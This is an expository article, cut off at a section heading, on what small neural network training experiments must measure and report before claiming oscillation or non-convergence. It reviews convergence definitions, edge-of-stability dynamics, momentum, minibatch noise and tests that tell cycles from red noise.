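# Reporting standards for small-scale experiments claiming oscillation or non-convergence in neural network training

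## What it means to say that training oscillates or does not converge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes those weights step by step until the function gives useful outputs. Loosely speaking, training converges when it settles down. Researchers who train small networks often see the error fall, rise and fall again, and conclude that training oscillates or never converges. Reporting standards for such experiments concern what a researcher has to measure and disclose before a few error curves can support that conclusion. The word "converge" has several meanings in the literature, and a single run can converge in one sense but not in another.

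### A training run

The loss, written L(θ), measures how badly the network with weights θ does on its training examples, averaged over all of them. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

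The counter t is the step number, and the learning rate η is the factor that multiplies the gradient at each update. Full-batch training computes the gradient from all the training examples. Minibatch training, also called stochastic gradient descent or SGD, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random subset, which takes less computation but gives a noisier result. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with 1,000 examples and minibatches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps.

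A run is one complete training of one network from one starting state. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The horizon is the number of steps the researcher observes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, which allows new measurements later. A seed does not always fix all the randomness in a run. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small changes to the starting weights alter the trained network, lists hardware non-determinism as one of the random factors in training, along with batch sampling and random alterations of the training examples.

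With full batches and a constant learning rate, the same weights always lead to the same next weights. Farid (2026) uses full batches in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* so that any irregularity left in the curve must come from the update rule itself. Minibatches make the rule random, which changes what happens at a stationary point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. A full-batch run that lands exactly on a stationary point stays there. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) points out that a minibatch run may leave it, because the gradient over a subset of the examples can be nonzero even where the gradient over all of them is zero.

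### What may or may not converge

A sequence of numbers converges to a limit if, for any positive tolerance, there is a step after which every value lies within that tolerance of the limit. This definition covers infinitely many steps, but a training run is finite.

In the strictest sense in common use, training converges when the weights converge. If the weights of a full-batch run at a constant learning rate converge, the difference between one step and the next shrinks to zero. That difference equals −η∇L(θ), so the gradient norm shrinks to zero as well. However, the gradient norm can shrink to zero without the weights converging. For example, with a single weight w and loss e^(−w), each step raises w by ηe^(−w), so the loss and the gradient both approach zero while w grows forever, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Something similar happens in real classifiers trained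 with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Regions of low loss extend outwards from the origin, and in the experiments of *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), the weights kept moving slowly away from the origin after reaching low loss, so they failed to converge without oscillating.

The loss can settle while the weights and the gradient norm do not. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported this pattern in large image and language networks.

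A network's weights can change while all its predictions stay the same, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the output. Predictions can also change while a summary score stays roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which image classifiers had fairly stable accuracy while their predictions on individual images varied a great deal.

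Researchers often track a measured behaviour, such as test accuracy or the share of questions that a model answers in a certain way, and then tend to judge convergence by a threshold. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a study of recurrent networks (networks that feed their own past state back in), counts a network as having failed to converge to a local minimum if its mean accuracy and reliability over the last 100 epochs are below 0.7. It counts training as unstable if both scores first exceed 0.8 and performance then drops below 0.6 for more than 300 epochs. Anyone can check these rules, but they differ from the mathematical definition, since a network whose scores stay constant at 0.65 counts as having failed to converge while one whose scores keep moving between 0.8 and 0.95 does not.

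Each of these quantities also has a time average, the mean of all its values so far. Suppose a quantity alternates between 1 and 3, starting at 1. It has no limit because it keeps returning to both values. The average of its first T values is 2 when T is even and 2 − 1/T when T is odd, so the average converges to 2, a value the quantity never takes. A plot of only the running average therefore flattens out, even though the quantity keeps oscillating.

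Zhang and colleagues produced such a cycle with plain gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two coordinates quickly reached a stationary point. At 0.04, they jumped among a few points throughout the last 500 of 2,000 steps. The function value and the gradient norm jumped too, but their time averages settled. The average gradient norm settled above zero because gradient descent moves only where the gradient is not zero.

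The study of games distinguishes "average-iterate" convergence, in which the time average of the players' values settles, from "last-iterate" convergence, in which the latest values settle. In these games, one player lowers a quantity that the other raises, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) reports that most known results for such games guarantee an equilibrium only for the time average, and that the latest values commonly diverge or cycle.

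A time average can fail to converge. For example, if a quantity is 1 for one step, 3 for two steps, 1 for four, 3 for eight, with each stretch twice as long as the last, its average swings between about 1.67 and 2.33 forever. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz showing that even a bounded system with a continuous, deterministic update can have a time average without a limit. They leave open whether gradient descent on a neural network can behave this way.

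That leaves the distribution of the weights. Picture a thousand runs with the same settings and different seeds, and the cloud that their weights form at step t. The cloud can stop changing shape while every point in it keeps moving. A theorem in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) covers the simplest case, a single weight x with loss ½dx², where each gradient carries independent normal noise of variance σ². The update is

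$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta d)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

with ξ for the noise. If the variance v of x has stopped changing, it must satisfy v = (1 − ηd)²v + η²σ², which gives

$$v = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{d\,(2-\eta d)}$$

For 0 < ηd < 2, the distribution of x does converge, to a normal distribution with mean zero and this variance. With d = σ = 1, the weight eventually fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.01. The standard deviation never becomes zero while the learning rate stays constant.

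Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a broader version for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. If the constant learning rate is small enough, two runs that start from different weights but see the same data approach each other exponentially fast, so the final distribution does not depend on the starting weights. The time average of the weights also converges, though in general to a point slightly off the minimum. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and the evidence for them is empirical and more limited. Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained four copies of VGG16, an image-classification network, from different starting weights at a constant learning rate. The weights took quite different paths, but test accuracy settled into about the same range in all four runs. Four runs of one architecture show that this can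 happen, and Chandramoorthy and colleagues claim no more than that for the figure.

### Oscillation and its look-alikes

Oscillation is repeated back-and-forth movement produced by the training dynamics, whereas fluctuation is irregular variation caused by minibatch sampling or measurement error. The single noisy weight above fluctuates, at least for small learning rates, because without the noise it would go straight to zero. The 1–3 cycle is an oscillation because it occurs without any noise. Published usage is looser. Li and colleagues, for instance, write that SGD with a constant step size "oscillates" around the mean of its stationary distribution, which is fluctuation in the sense used here. Readers may mistake this for a claim that SGD cycles.

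One formula separates several of the other cases. Let a quantity equal 2 + rᵗ at step t.

- With r = −1 it alternates between 3 and 1 forever. It oscillates and does not converge.
- With r = −0.9 it still alternates above and below 2, but the swings shrink, and from step 44 on they are smaller than 0.01. This oscillation is a transient, behaviour that lasts for a while and then dies out, and the quantity converges.
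- With r = −1.1 the swings grow past any bound and exceed 100 by step 49.

Over the first five steps the three sequences look much alike.

The last case is divergence to infinity. Mathematicians also use "diverges" for any sequence without a limit, including the 1–3 cycle, so the word can be ambiguous. In experiments, the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Farid marks a run as diverged when the loss exceeds 50 or is no longer a finite number.

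A single spike in the loss does not show that a run oscillates, let alone that it fails to converge, because one rise and one fall involve no repetition. Farid works through an example with two weights in which the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps, then decays, and the weights come to rest.

### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim is a claim that a pattern occurred at least once in a stated setup. One run can establish it if the researcher documents the run well enough for others to check and the measurements show the pattern named in the claim. A curve that goes up and down is not enough to establish an *oscillation*. The researcher must also rule out fluctuation, which is much easier with a full-batch run.

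A frequency claim is that the pattern occurs in a stated share of runs of one setup. Supporting it requires several runs with different seeds, chosen without regard to their outcomes, and a count of every run. Farid trained a one-block transformer (a very small relative of the networks behind language models) by full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates with each of three seeds, where the seed changed both the data and the initial weights. At the smallest learning rates, the loss alternated at every step in all three seeds, a symptom of the regime called the edge of stability. The limit of trainability was less consistent across seeds. With one seed, every run at a learning rate of 2.04 or more diverged. With another, a run at 1.68 diverged and a run at 2.47 did not. A researcher who had tried only the first of these seeds would have reported a clean limit around 2. The three seeds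 show that the limit varies, but they are too few to estimate how often it falls within a given range.

An asymptotic claim holds that the pattern continues however long training lasts. Measurements alone cannot establish this, because the quantity could settle one step after they end, so the claim also needs an argument about the update rule. For example, if a full-batch run at a constant learning rate returns to exactly the same weights, it must repeat the same path forever, because the same weights always lead to the same next weights. If the optimiser keeps a memory of past gradients, as momentum does, that memory must also return to the same state. This argument does not apply to minibatch training. A longer run can still make an asymptotic claim more credible, which is why Zhang and colleagues extended one of their runs from 90 epochs to 300. The length of the measurement window also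 limits even modest claims about periods. Farid recorded the last 400 losses of each run and declined to claim any cycle longer than two steps, on the ground that 400 values could not resolve one on top of a slowly drifting loss.

A general claim extends the pattern to other networks, data, optimisers or scales. It needs evidence from a range of these, or a proof whose assumptions they meet. One counterexample refutes the claim if it is unrestricted. Zhang and colleagues reported a counterexample to the claim in their own title. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a small image data set, the gradient norm went to zero, so they limit their conclusion to larger tasks on which the model does not overfit the data.

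A single documented run can establish an existence claim and none of the other three. But the sentence "training oscillates" can express any of the four, from a report of one run to a law about neural networks.

### An invented experiment

The following worked example is invented. A researcher trains a two-layer network by minibatch gradient descent at a constant learning rate for 5,000 steps, once with each of three seeds. A script logs the loss every 50 steps, which gives 100 values per run. Each curve rises and falls about three times. The write-up shows the curves and concludes that "training never converges".

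The word "never" makes this an asymptotic claim. "Training", with no network or learning rate attached, makes it a general one as well. The conclusion leaves these questions open:

- Does the logged loss come from the latest minibatch or from the whole training set?
- What did the weights, the gradient norm and the predictions do while the loss rose and fell?
- Could minibatch sampling alone produce three humps in a curve of 100 points?
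- What happened in the 49 steps between one logged value and the next?
- Do the humps come at the same steps in all three runs, and do they shrink?
- What would the curves have looked like at step 50,000?
- If three runs out of three show the pattern, how often would it appear among a hundred new seeds, and did the researcher train any runs that the write-up leaves out?
- Would the humps survive a smaller learning rate, or full batches?
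- Would a wider network, other data or another optimiser show them at all?

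## What can make training oscillate

The three humps in the invented experiment could come from minibatch noise alone or from one of several mechanisms that make the loss rise and fall without noise. A researcher can use the update rule behind each cause to estimate how long the swings last and how they change at a lower learning rate. The causes differ more in these two respects than in the shape of their loss curves.

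### Steps that are too large

Take a single weight x with loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

Gradient descent with learning rate η on the loss λx²/2, which has curvature λ, multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, x approaches zero from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so x crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. When ηλ is exactly 2, x alternates between the same two values forever, and above 2 the jumps grow without limit. The stability threshold is therefore a curvature of 2/η.

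With many weights, a quadratic loss has a separate curvature along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and this rule applies to each direction separately. The steepest direction, whose curvature is called the sharpness, becomes unstable first. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1, which puts the threshold at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.09, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8, and the run converges. At 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the run diverges, although the shallow coordinate still converges.

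The weight can alternate around the minimum without the loss oscillating. On an exact quadratic, the loss depends only on the squared distance from the minimum, so when ηλ is between 1 and 2, the loss falls steadily while the weight crosses the minimum at every step. The loss zigzags only if it rises more steeply on one side of the minimum than on the other.

A rise in the full-batch loss is more informative because, under plain gradient descent, it shows that the step crossed a region with curvature above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. By the descent lemma, a step changes the loss by at most −½η(2 − ηB)‖∇L‖², where B is the largest curvature along the step, so the loss must fall if B is below 2/η. The lemma does not apply if the loss has kinks, so a rise in such a loss does not support this conclusion.

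### The edge of stability

Unlike the curvature of a quadratic, the curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full batches. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time. For about 215 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked.

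On a quadratic, the run would have diverged. Here the loss began falling again, unevenly from step to step but steadily over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and in a transformer trained on text. Avoiding it can take many more steps. For a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 data, they calculated that a learning rate small enough to stay below the threshold throughout would need at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

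They also cut the learning rate partway through a run, at step 6,000, from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new threshold. By the rule above, the swings should die down after such a cut and return when the sharpness reaches the new threshold. A researcher who watches only the next few hundred steps could therefore wrongly report that the cut ended the swings for good. The swings stay away only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training would otherwise reach.

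Some small networks never reach the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 subsets at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness stayed below the threshold with 100 or 200 images but reached it with more than 1,000. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023), Kalra, He and Barkeshli found that networks in the standard parameterisation with large initial weights also did not reach the edge, even when the loss had fallen below 0.00001. Two small experiments with nearly identical written descriptions can therefore differ in whether they oscillate.

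With minibatches, the sharpness does not always level off at a fixed value. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with identifying a quantity, batch sharpness, that does level off at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of the minibatch loss along that minibatch's own gradient. The sharpness of the full loss stays lower. The researcher in the invented experiment used minibatches, so the run could be at this stochastic version of the edge even if the measured full-batch sharpness was well below 2/η.

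### Why the swings stay bounded

A leading explanation, by Damian and colleagues, is that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. As *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) summarises it, the fast alternation along the steepest direction produces a slow drift towards flatter regions. Farid writes the feedback as two equations. In the first, each step still multiplies the displacement q along the steepest direction by 1 − ηλ, but λ is now the current sharpness. The second gives the change in the sharpness over one step:

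$$\Delta\lambda = \eta\,(\alpha - c\,q^2)$$

The constant α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and c is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. While q is small, λ rises. Once λ passes 2/η, q grows until cq² exceeds α and λ falls. Then q shrinks and λ starts to rise again.

This gives the pattern two time scales. The weights alternate every step, while the size of the alternation rises and falls much more slowly. For small disturbances around the balance point (λ = 2/η, q² = α/c), the slow period is about 2π/(η√(2α)) steps. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the sharpness would otherwise rise by 0.1 per step, then α = 10 and the slow period is about 140 steps. Training at the edge of stability can therefore produce both a zigzag and broad waves in the loss curve.

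Those waves may be strongest early on. *Rod Flow* (2026), which models the edge with a differential equation, describes wild spikes in the gradient norm as training reaches the edge, followed by a stage in which the norm is smooth and the sharpness stays at 2/η. A run may therefore still be at the edge after the spikes fade.

Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove under technical conditions that gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a stationary point with sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If all the stationary points near the path are that sharp, the weights have no nearby point to converge to, but they can still stay bounded if the loss flattens out further away. For example, gradient descent on 20θ₁² + θ₂² diverges at a learning rate of 2/39, just above the threshold of 2/40. It no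 longer diverges when tanh is applied to the loss, which flattens the sides but leaves the bottom almost unchanged. Similarly, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 2/30, a network without activation functions diverged, while versions with tanh or ReLU units trained.

Oscillation at the edge of stability can also be temporary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, study a model with four scalar weights and loss ½(1 − xyzw)², initialized so that x = z and y = w. The product xy alternates between values above and below its target of 1 at every step. But the weights at every second step follow a smooth, nearly parabolic curve to a minimum with sharpness slightly below the stability threshold, which is 10 at a learning rate of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues trained the model at this learning rate from a grid of starting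 points for 50,000 steps each, and a large region of the grid ended at minima with sharpness between 9.9 and 10. These runs converged, but if they had been stopped early, they would have shown only the alternation.

None of these explanations has replaced the others. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several more proposals, including some based on bifurcation theory, the study of how a system's long-run behaviour changes with its settings.

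### Period doubling

On some losses, a larger learning rate makes the cycle more complicated. Farid uses the function (u² − 1)²/4, which has two minima, each with curvature 2. When ηλ is just above 2, the weight settles into a cycle of two values. The cycle has four values at about 2.48 and eight near 2.58. From about 2.62, Farid found no cycle of 64 steps or fewer. This sequence is the period-doubling route to chaos. At its end, the curve looks random even though the update contains no randomness, so an irregular curve is not enough to conclude that noise is the cause.

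Ghosh and colleagues prove that cycles of two steps exist in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without activation functions between them. They trained such networks to reproduce a target matrix, whose singular values σ measure the strength of its independent components. With L layers, a component starts to cycle when the learning rate exceeds

$$\frac{2}{L\,\sigma^{\,2-2/L}}$$

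In the experiment, L was 3 and the singular values were 10, 9.5 and 9, which gives learning-rate thresholds of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. Between the first two thresholds only the strongest component keeps cycling, and above the third all three do. The swings grew with the learning rate. The cycles persist, and the loss stops improving while they do. A small enough learning rate removes them permanently here, because even the flattest minimum has a fixed sharpness of 3 × 10^(4/3), or about 65.

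It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. Ghosh and colleagues note that nonlinear networks often have directions of negative curvature at the end of training, along which the weights can escape instead of oscillating across the same valley. The behavior also depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks with full batches and found clean period doubling on 5,000 random examples. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness instead covered dense bands of values and varied slowly, with correlations over long stretches of training.

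The transformer in Farid's experiment also behaved less regularly than the simple models. As the learning rate rose, its step-by-step alternation became larger and more erratic. None of the 144 runs that did not diverge settled at a fixed point. In the 26 he examined more closely, between two and six curvatures exceeded 2/η at once, whereas the two-equation model above allows for only one. Full-batch training on realistic tasks can therefore produce slow, irregular variation that someone could easily mistake for noise.

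### Minibatch noise

With minibatches, each step shrinks the existing spread of the weight and adds new spread from the error in the gradient. These effects balance at the stationary variance from the previous section, v = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), where λ is the curvature. For η = 0.1, λ = 1 and σ² = 1, v is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. The average loss is then ½λv above the minimum, or about 0.026. This gap is the noise floor, and it falls to about 0.0025 at a learning rate of 0.01.

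If the learning rate is constant and the noise does not vanish, the weights cannot settle, so observing that they did not settle only confirms what the update rule guarantees. However, if a network fits the training data so well that every example's gradient is zero at the same weights, the noise vanishes there and a minibatch run can converge.

Noise can also produce slow humps. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the weight's current value, so the correlation between the weight now and k steps later is (1 − ηλ)^k. For small ηλ, a random excursion therefore lasts about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 500 steps in a shallow direction with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.02. When ηλ is small, a direction's average contribution to the loss, ½λv, is about ησ²/4 whatever the curvature. With equal noise, a shallow direction therefore adds about as much to the loss as a steep one, but its contribution varies more slowly.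 A run of 5,000 steps can fit about ten 500-step excursions, so three visible humps in the invented experiment would be unremarkable.

A smaller learning rate makes the excursions smaller but longer, so humps that lengthen when the learning rate falls are not evidence of a cycle. At large learning rates, noise and instability combine. When ηλ exceeds 1, successive values tend to have opposite signs, and as ηλ approaches 2, the variance grows without bound. With λ = σ = 1, the variance is 19 at a learning rate of 1.9. Kalra and colleagues found their results robust at batch sizes around 512, but they report that noise dominates at smaller ones and is hard to separate from the underlying dynamics.

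### Momentum

An optimiser with momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves along that sum. In the simplest version, Polyak momentum, the weight on the quadratic follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \beta\,x_{t-1}$$

where β, usually close to 1, sets how long the memory lasts. The weight now behaves like a ball rolling in a bowl with some friction, which overshoots the bottom and comes back.

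To find the period, substitute x_t = r^t, which gives r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. If ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)², the solutions are complex numbers of size √β, so x swings back and forth while its amplitude shrinks by a factor of √β per step. Each step advances the swing by an angle ω, where

$$\cos\omega = \frac{1+\beta-\eta\lambda}{2\sqrt{\beta}}$$

For β = 0.99 and ηλ = 0.01, a full swing takes about 63 steps and each swing is 73% as large as the previous one, so several are visible. For β = 0.9, a swing takes about 71 steps, but the amplitude falls to about 2% of its initial value in that time, so the curve shows a single overshoot. Because the loss depends on x², the loss rises and falls twice per swing.

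When β is close to 1, the period is roughly 2π/√(ηλ), so dividing the learning rate by four doubles it, to 126 steps in the first example. The amplitude still shrinks at the same rate per step, so fewer swings are visible, and they disappear when ηλ falls below (1 − √β)². The run converges without noise, but minibatch noise perturbs the weight at every step, so the oscillation never quite dies out. The curve then has a preferred period but irregular heights, and looks very much like a sustained cycle.

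Momentum also moves the edge of stability, so 2/η is the wrong threshold for a run that uses it. For Polyak momentum, the threshold is a sharpness of (2 + 2β)/η. For Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, it is (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). With β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the thresholds are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with both versions and found that the sharpness leveled off at the predicted values.

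### Adam and slingshot spikes

Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient for each weight. It then moves the weight by ηm/√v, apart from small corrections, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient is constant, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so the step has length η regardless of the gradient's size.

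Adaptive optimisers also have an edge of stability, but the plain threshold of 2/η does not describe it. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad and two other methods in full-batch training of a network on CIFAR-10, using a threshold corrected for each optimiser. The measured level still sometimes differed from the prediction by an amount that depended on the optimiser. The paper proposes a new measure that removes most of these offsets.

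Adam can also produce slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the training loss late in training, together with a jump in the overall size of the weights. One route to a slingshot involves weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This can happen in a small classifier with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every answer is correct by a set margin.

1. The network fits all the examples, and the gradient vanishes.
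2. With the common settings of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, m fades within tens of steps and v over thousands.
3. Weight decay goes on shrinking the weights until some answer no longer has its margin, and the gradient returns.
4. The average m takes up a tenth of the new gradient at once, while v takes up only a thousandth of its square. If the old v has become negligible, the first step has length 0.1η/√0.001, or about 3.2η. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to about 6.6η by the twelfth.
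5. These oversized steps throw the weights out of the region of zero loss. The network then fits the examples again, and the process can repeat.

Cross-entropy has no region of zero gradient, so this account fits it less well, and slingshots may have more than one cause.

The time between spikes depends mainly on how quickly the weights shrink. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step removes one ten-thousandth of a weight, and a 10% reduction takes about 1,050 steps. If the learning rate is ten times smaller, the same reduction takes ten times as long and the jumps are ten times smaller. This could explain humps as wide as those in the invented experiment, but not in that experiment itself, because its optimiser keeps no running averages. (Weight decay combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, can make training periodic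 in a different way.)

### Opposing groups of examples

When training steps are unstable, the loss can oscillate on particular groups of training examples. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-18, an image-classification network, with full batches on CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on each image. Among the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next, they found pairs of groups that pulled the network in opposite directions. For example, images with a blue sky usually show an aeroplane, but some show something else. One step made the network more likely to classify every image with sky as a plane, and the next step reversed this. The loss on each group alternated between high and low, with growing swings, until the overall loss spiked.

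A made-up example shows why the overall loss can stay calm for so long. Let a weight w multiply a feature of size a. One group of examples has target 1 and the other target −1, and each makes up a share f of the data. With squared losses of ½(aw − 1)² and ½(aw + 1)², the two groups together contribute f(a²w² + 1) to the average loss. The curvature is 2fa², so

$$w_{t+1} = (1-2\eta f a^2)\,w_t$$

If a = 10 and f = 0.01, the curvature is 2, and at a learning rate of 1 the weight alternates forever. If it alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the loss on each group jumps between 0.125 and 1.125, but the groups' combined contribution to the average loss stays at 0.0125.

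The curvature in this example grows with the square of a. This matches Rosenfeld and Risteski's explanation of progressive sharpening, in which the network amplifies a large feature such as sky early in training because the feature is useful on average, and so becomes more sensitive to it. A smaller learning rate lets training remain stable at higher curvature, but the feature can keep growing until the curvature reaches the new limit. The prediction is therefore the same as for the edge of stability.

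They conjecture that opposing groups are a direct cause of that regime, but they don't claim a complete explanation. Large changes in these examples' losses are expected, because they picked the examples whose losses had just changed most. The stronger evidence is that the examples form recognisable pairs moving in opposite directions, and that similar patterns appeared across several image architectures, in transformers trained on text, and in small networks fitted to a one-dimensional curve. The last case is relevant to small experiments because it had no unusual examples in the ordinary sense. One group was a short interval of inputs and the other was its neighbours.

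### Two learners with opposed goals

When plain gradient descent minimises a single loss, only some kinds of oscillation can occur close to a stationary point. The Hessian of the loss is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and each step multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by a real number, 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. The displacement can therefore change steadily or switch sign at every step, but it cannot rotate slowly. Momentum makes rotation possible because each update also depends on earlier updates, and a second learner does so because it has a different objective.

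The simplest case is a game with the payoff xy, in which one player changes x to lower the payoff and the other changes y to raise it. If both take gradient steps at the same time,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,x_t$$

The equilibrium is at (0, 0). After one step, the squared distance from it is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², which simplifies to (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²) and rotates the point by arctan η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the point circles the equilibrium in about 63 steps and ends each turn about 37% farther away. The payoff rises and falls twice per turn.

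A smaller learning rate slows this down but doesn't stop it. At 0.01, a turn takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by about 3%. Since no positive learning rate makes the factor smaller than 1, the players never converge unless they start exactly at the equilibrium, whereas a small enough learning rate guarantees convergence on the quadratic.

The order of the updates also matters. If the second player responds to the new value of x instead of the old one, the update becomes

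$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,x_{t+1}$$

The matrix of this update has determinant 1, and for learning rates below 2 the players stay on a closed curve instead of spiralling outward. At a learning rate of 0.1, a full cycle still takes about 63 rounds. Two experimenters using the same game and learning rate could differ in one line of code, so that one reports divergence and the other a bounded cycle. Real adversarial networks have curved losses that can add damping or further instability, so these periods illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the period of any particular run.

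### The causes compared

The periods in the table are in steps and come from the simplified models above.

| Cause | Typical period | Response to a smaller learning rate | Does the loss still fall in the long run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step too large for a fixed curvature | 2, then 4, 8 or irregular at higher learning rates | Stops for good once η is below 2/λ | Not while the swings last; it cycles or diverges |
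| Edge of stability | 2, with slower waves of about 2π/(η√(2α)) | Dies down, then returns if the sharpness reaches the new 2/η | Yes |
| Minibatch noise | None; random excursions last about 1/(ηλ) | Smaller but longer excursions | Only down to the noise floor, which is lower |
| Momentum | About 2π/√(ηλ) in the weights, half that in the loss | Longer swings, of which fewer are visible | Yes, down to the noise floor with minibatches |
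| Adam with weight decay (slingshots) | Irregular, often a thousand or more | Rarer and smaller spikes | It usually recovers after each spike |
| Opposing groups of examples | 2 in the loss of each group, with occasional spikes overall | As at the edge of stability | Yes |
| Two learners with opposed goals | 2π/arctan η, or 63 at η = 0.1 | Slower circles that still do not converge | The learners share no loss; the payoff keeps swinging |

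## Telling a cycle from noise in one training curve

Several of the causes above could produce a loss curve with three humps. Before looking for a mechanism, a researcher should find out how often noise alone would produce such a curve. That depends mainly on how closely each point on the curve resembles the one before it.

### Neighbouring points share information

Let ρ be the correlation between consecutive logged values after removing any overall trend. On a training curve, ρ is usually well above zero because each step changes the weights only a little. For example, suppose the single noisy weight from the previous section has a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01. By the formula given there, its values 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. The loss depends on the square of the weight, and for normally distributed noise the squares have a correlation of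 0.95², or about 0.9. Logging this loss every 50 steps therefore gives ρ ≈ 0.9.

The simplest model of such a series is first-order autocorrelation:

$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here y is the deviation from the mean, t counts logged values rather than training steps, and the ε are independent random shocks. Values k entries apart have correlation ρᵏ. If each value has variance σ², the mean of n values has a variance of about

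$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Independent values would give σ² divided by their number, so the n correlated values are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For the invented experiment, with 100 logged points and ρ = 0.9, it is about 5. (The formula is an approximation for long records, and the exact sum gives 5.8.) An error bar on the average loss that treats the 100 points as independent is too short by a factor of about 4.

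Only a longer run adds much information about the mean. If the script logged more often, say every 5 steps, it would record 1,000 values with ρ ≈ 0.99, and the effective sample size would still be about 5.

### How noise makes waves

Apart from its mean, any record of 100 values is a sum of waves that fit into the record once, twice, three times and so on up to 50 times. A periodogram shows the strength of each wave. In independent noise, all of them are equally strong on average. In first-order autocorrelated noise, the average strength at a frequency of f cycles per logged value is proportional to

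$$\frac{1}{1-2\rho\cos(2\pi f)+\rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.9, this is 361 times larger at the slow end than at the fast end. The five slowest waves carry about three quarters of the variance. Their strengths vary at random from one curve to the next, and often one of them dominates. The curve then has two, three or four broad humps with small wiggles on top, although the process has no preferred period. Astronomers call noise with strong slow variations red noise.

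### A test against noise without a cycle

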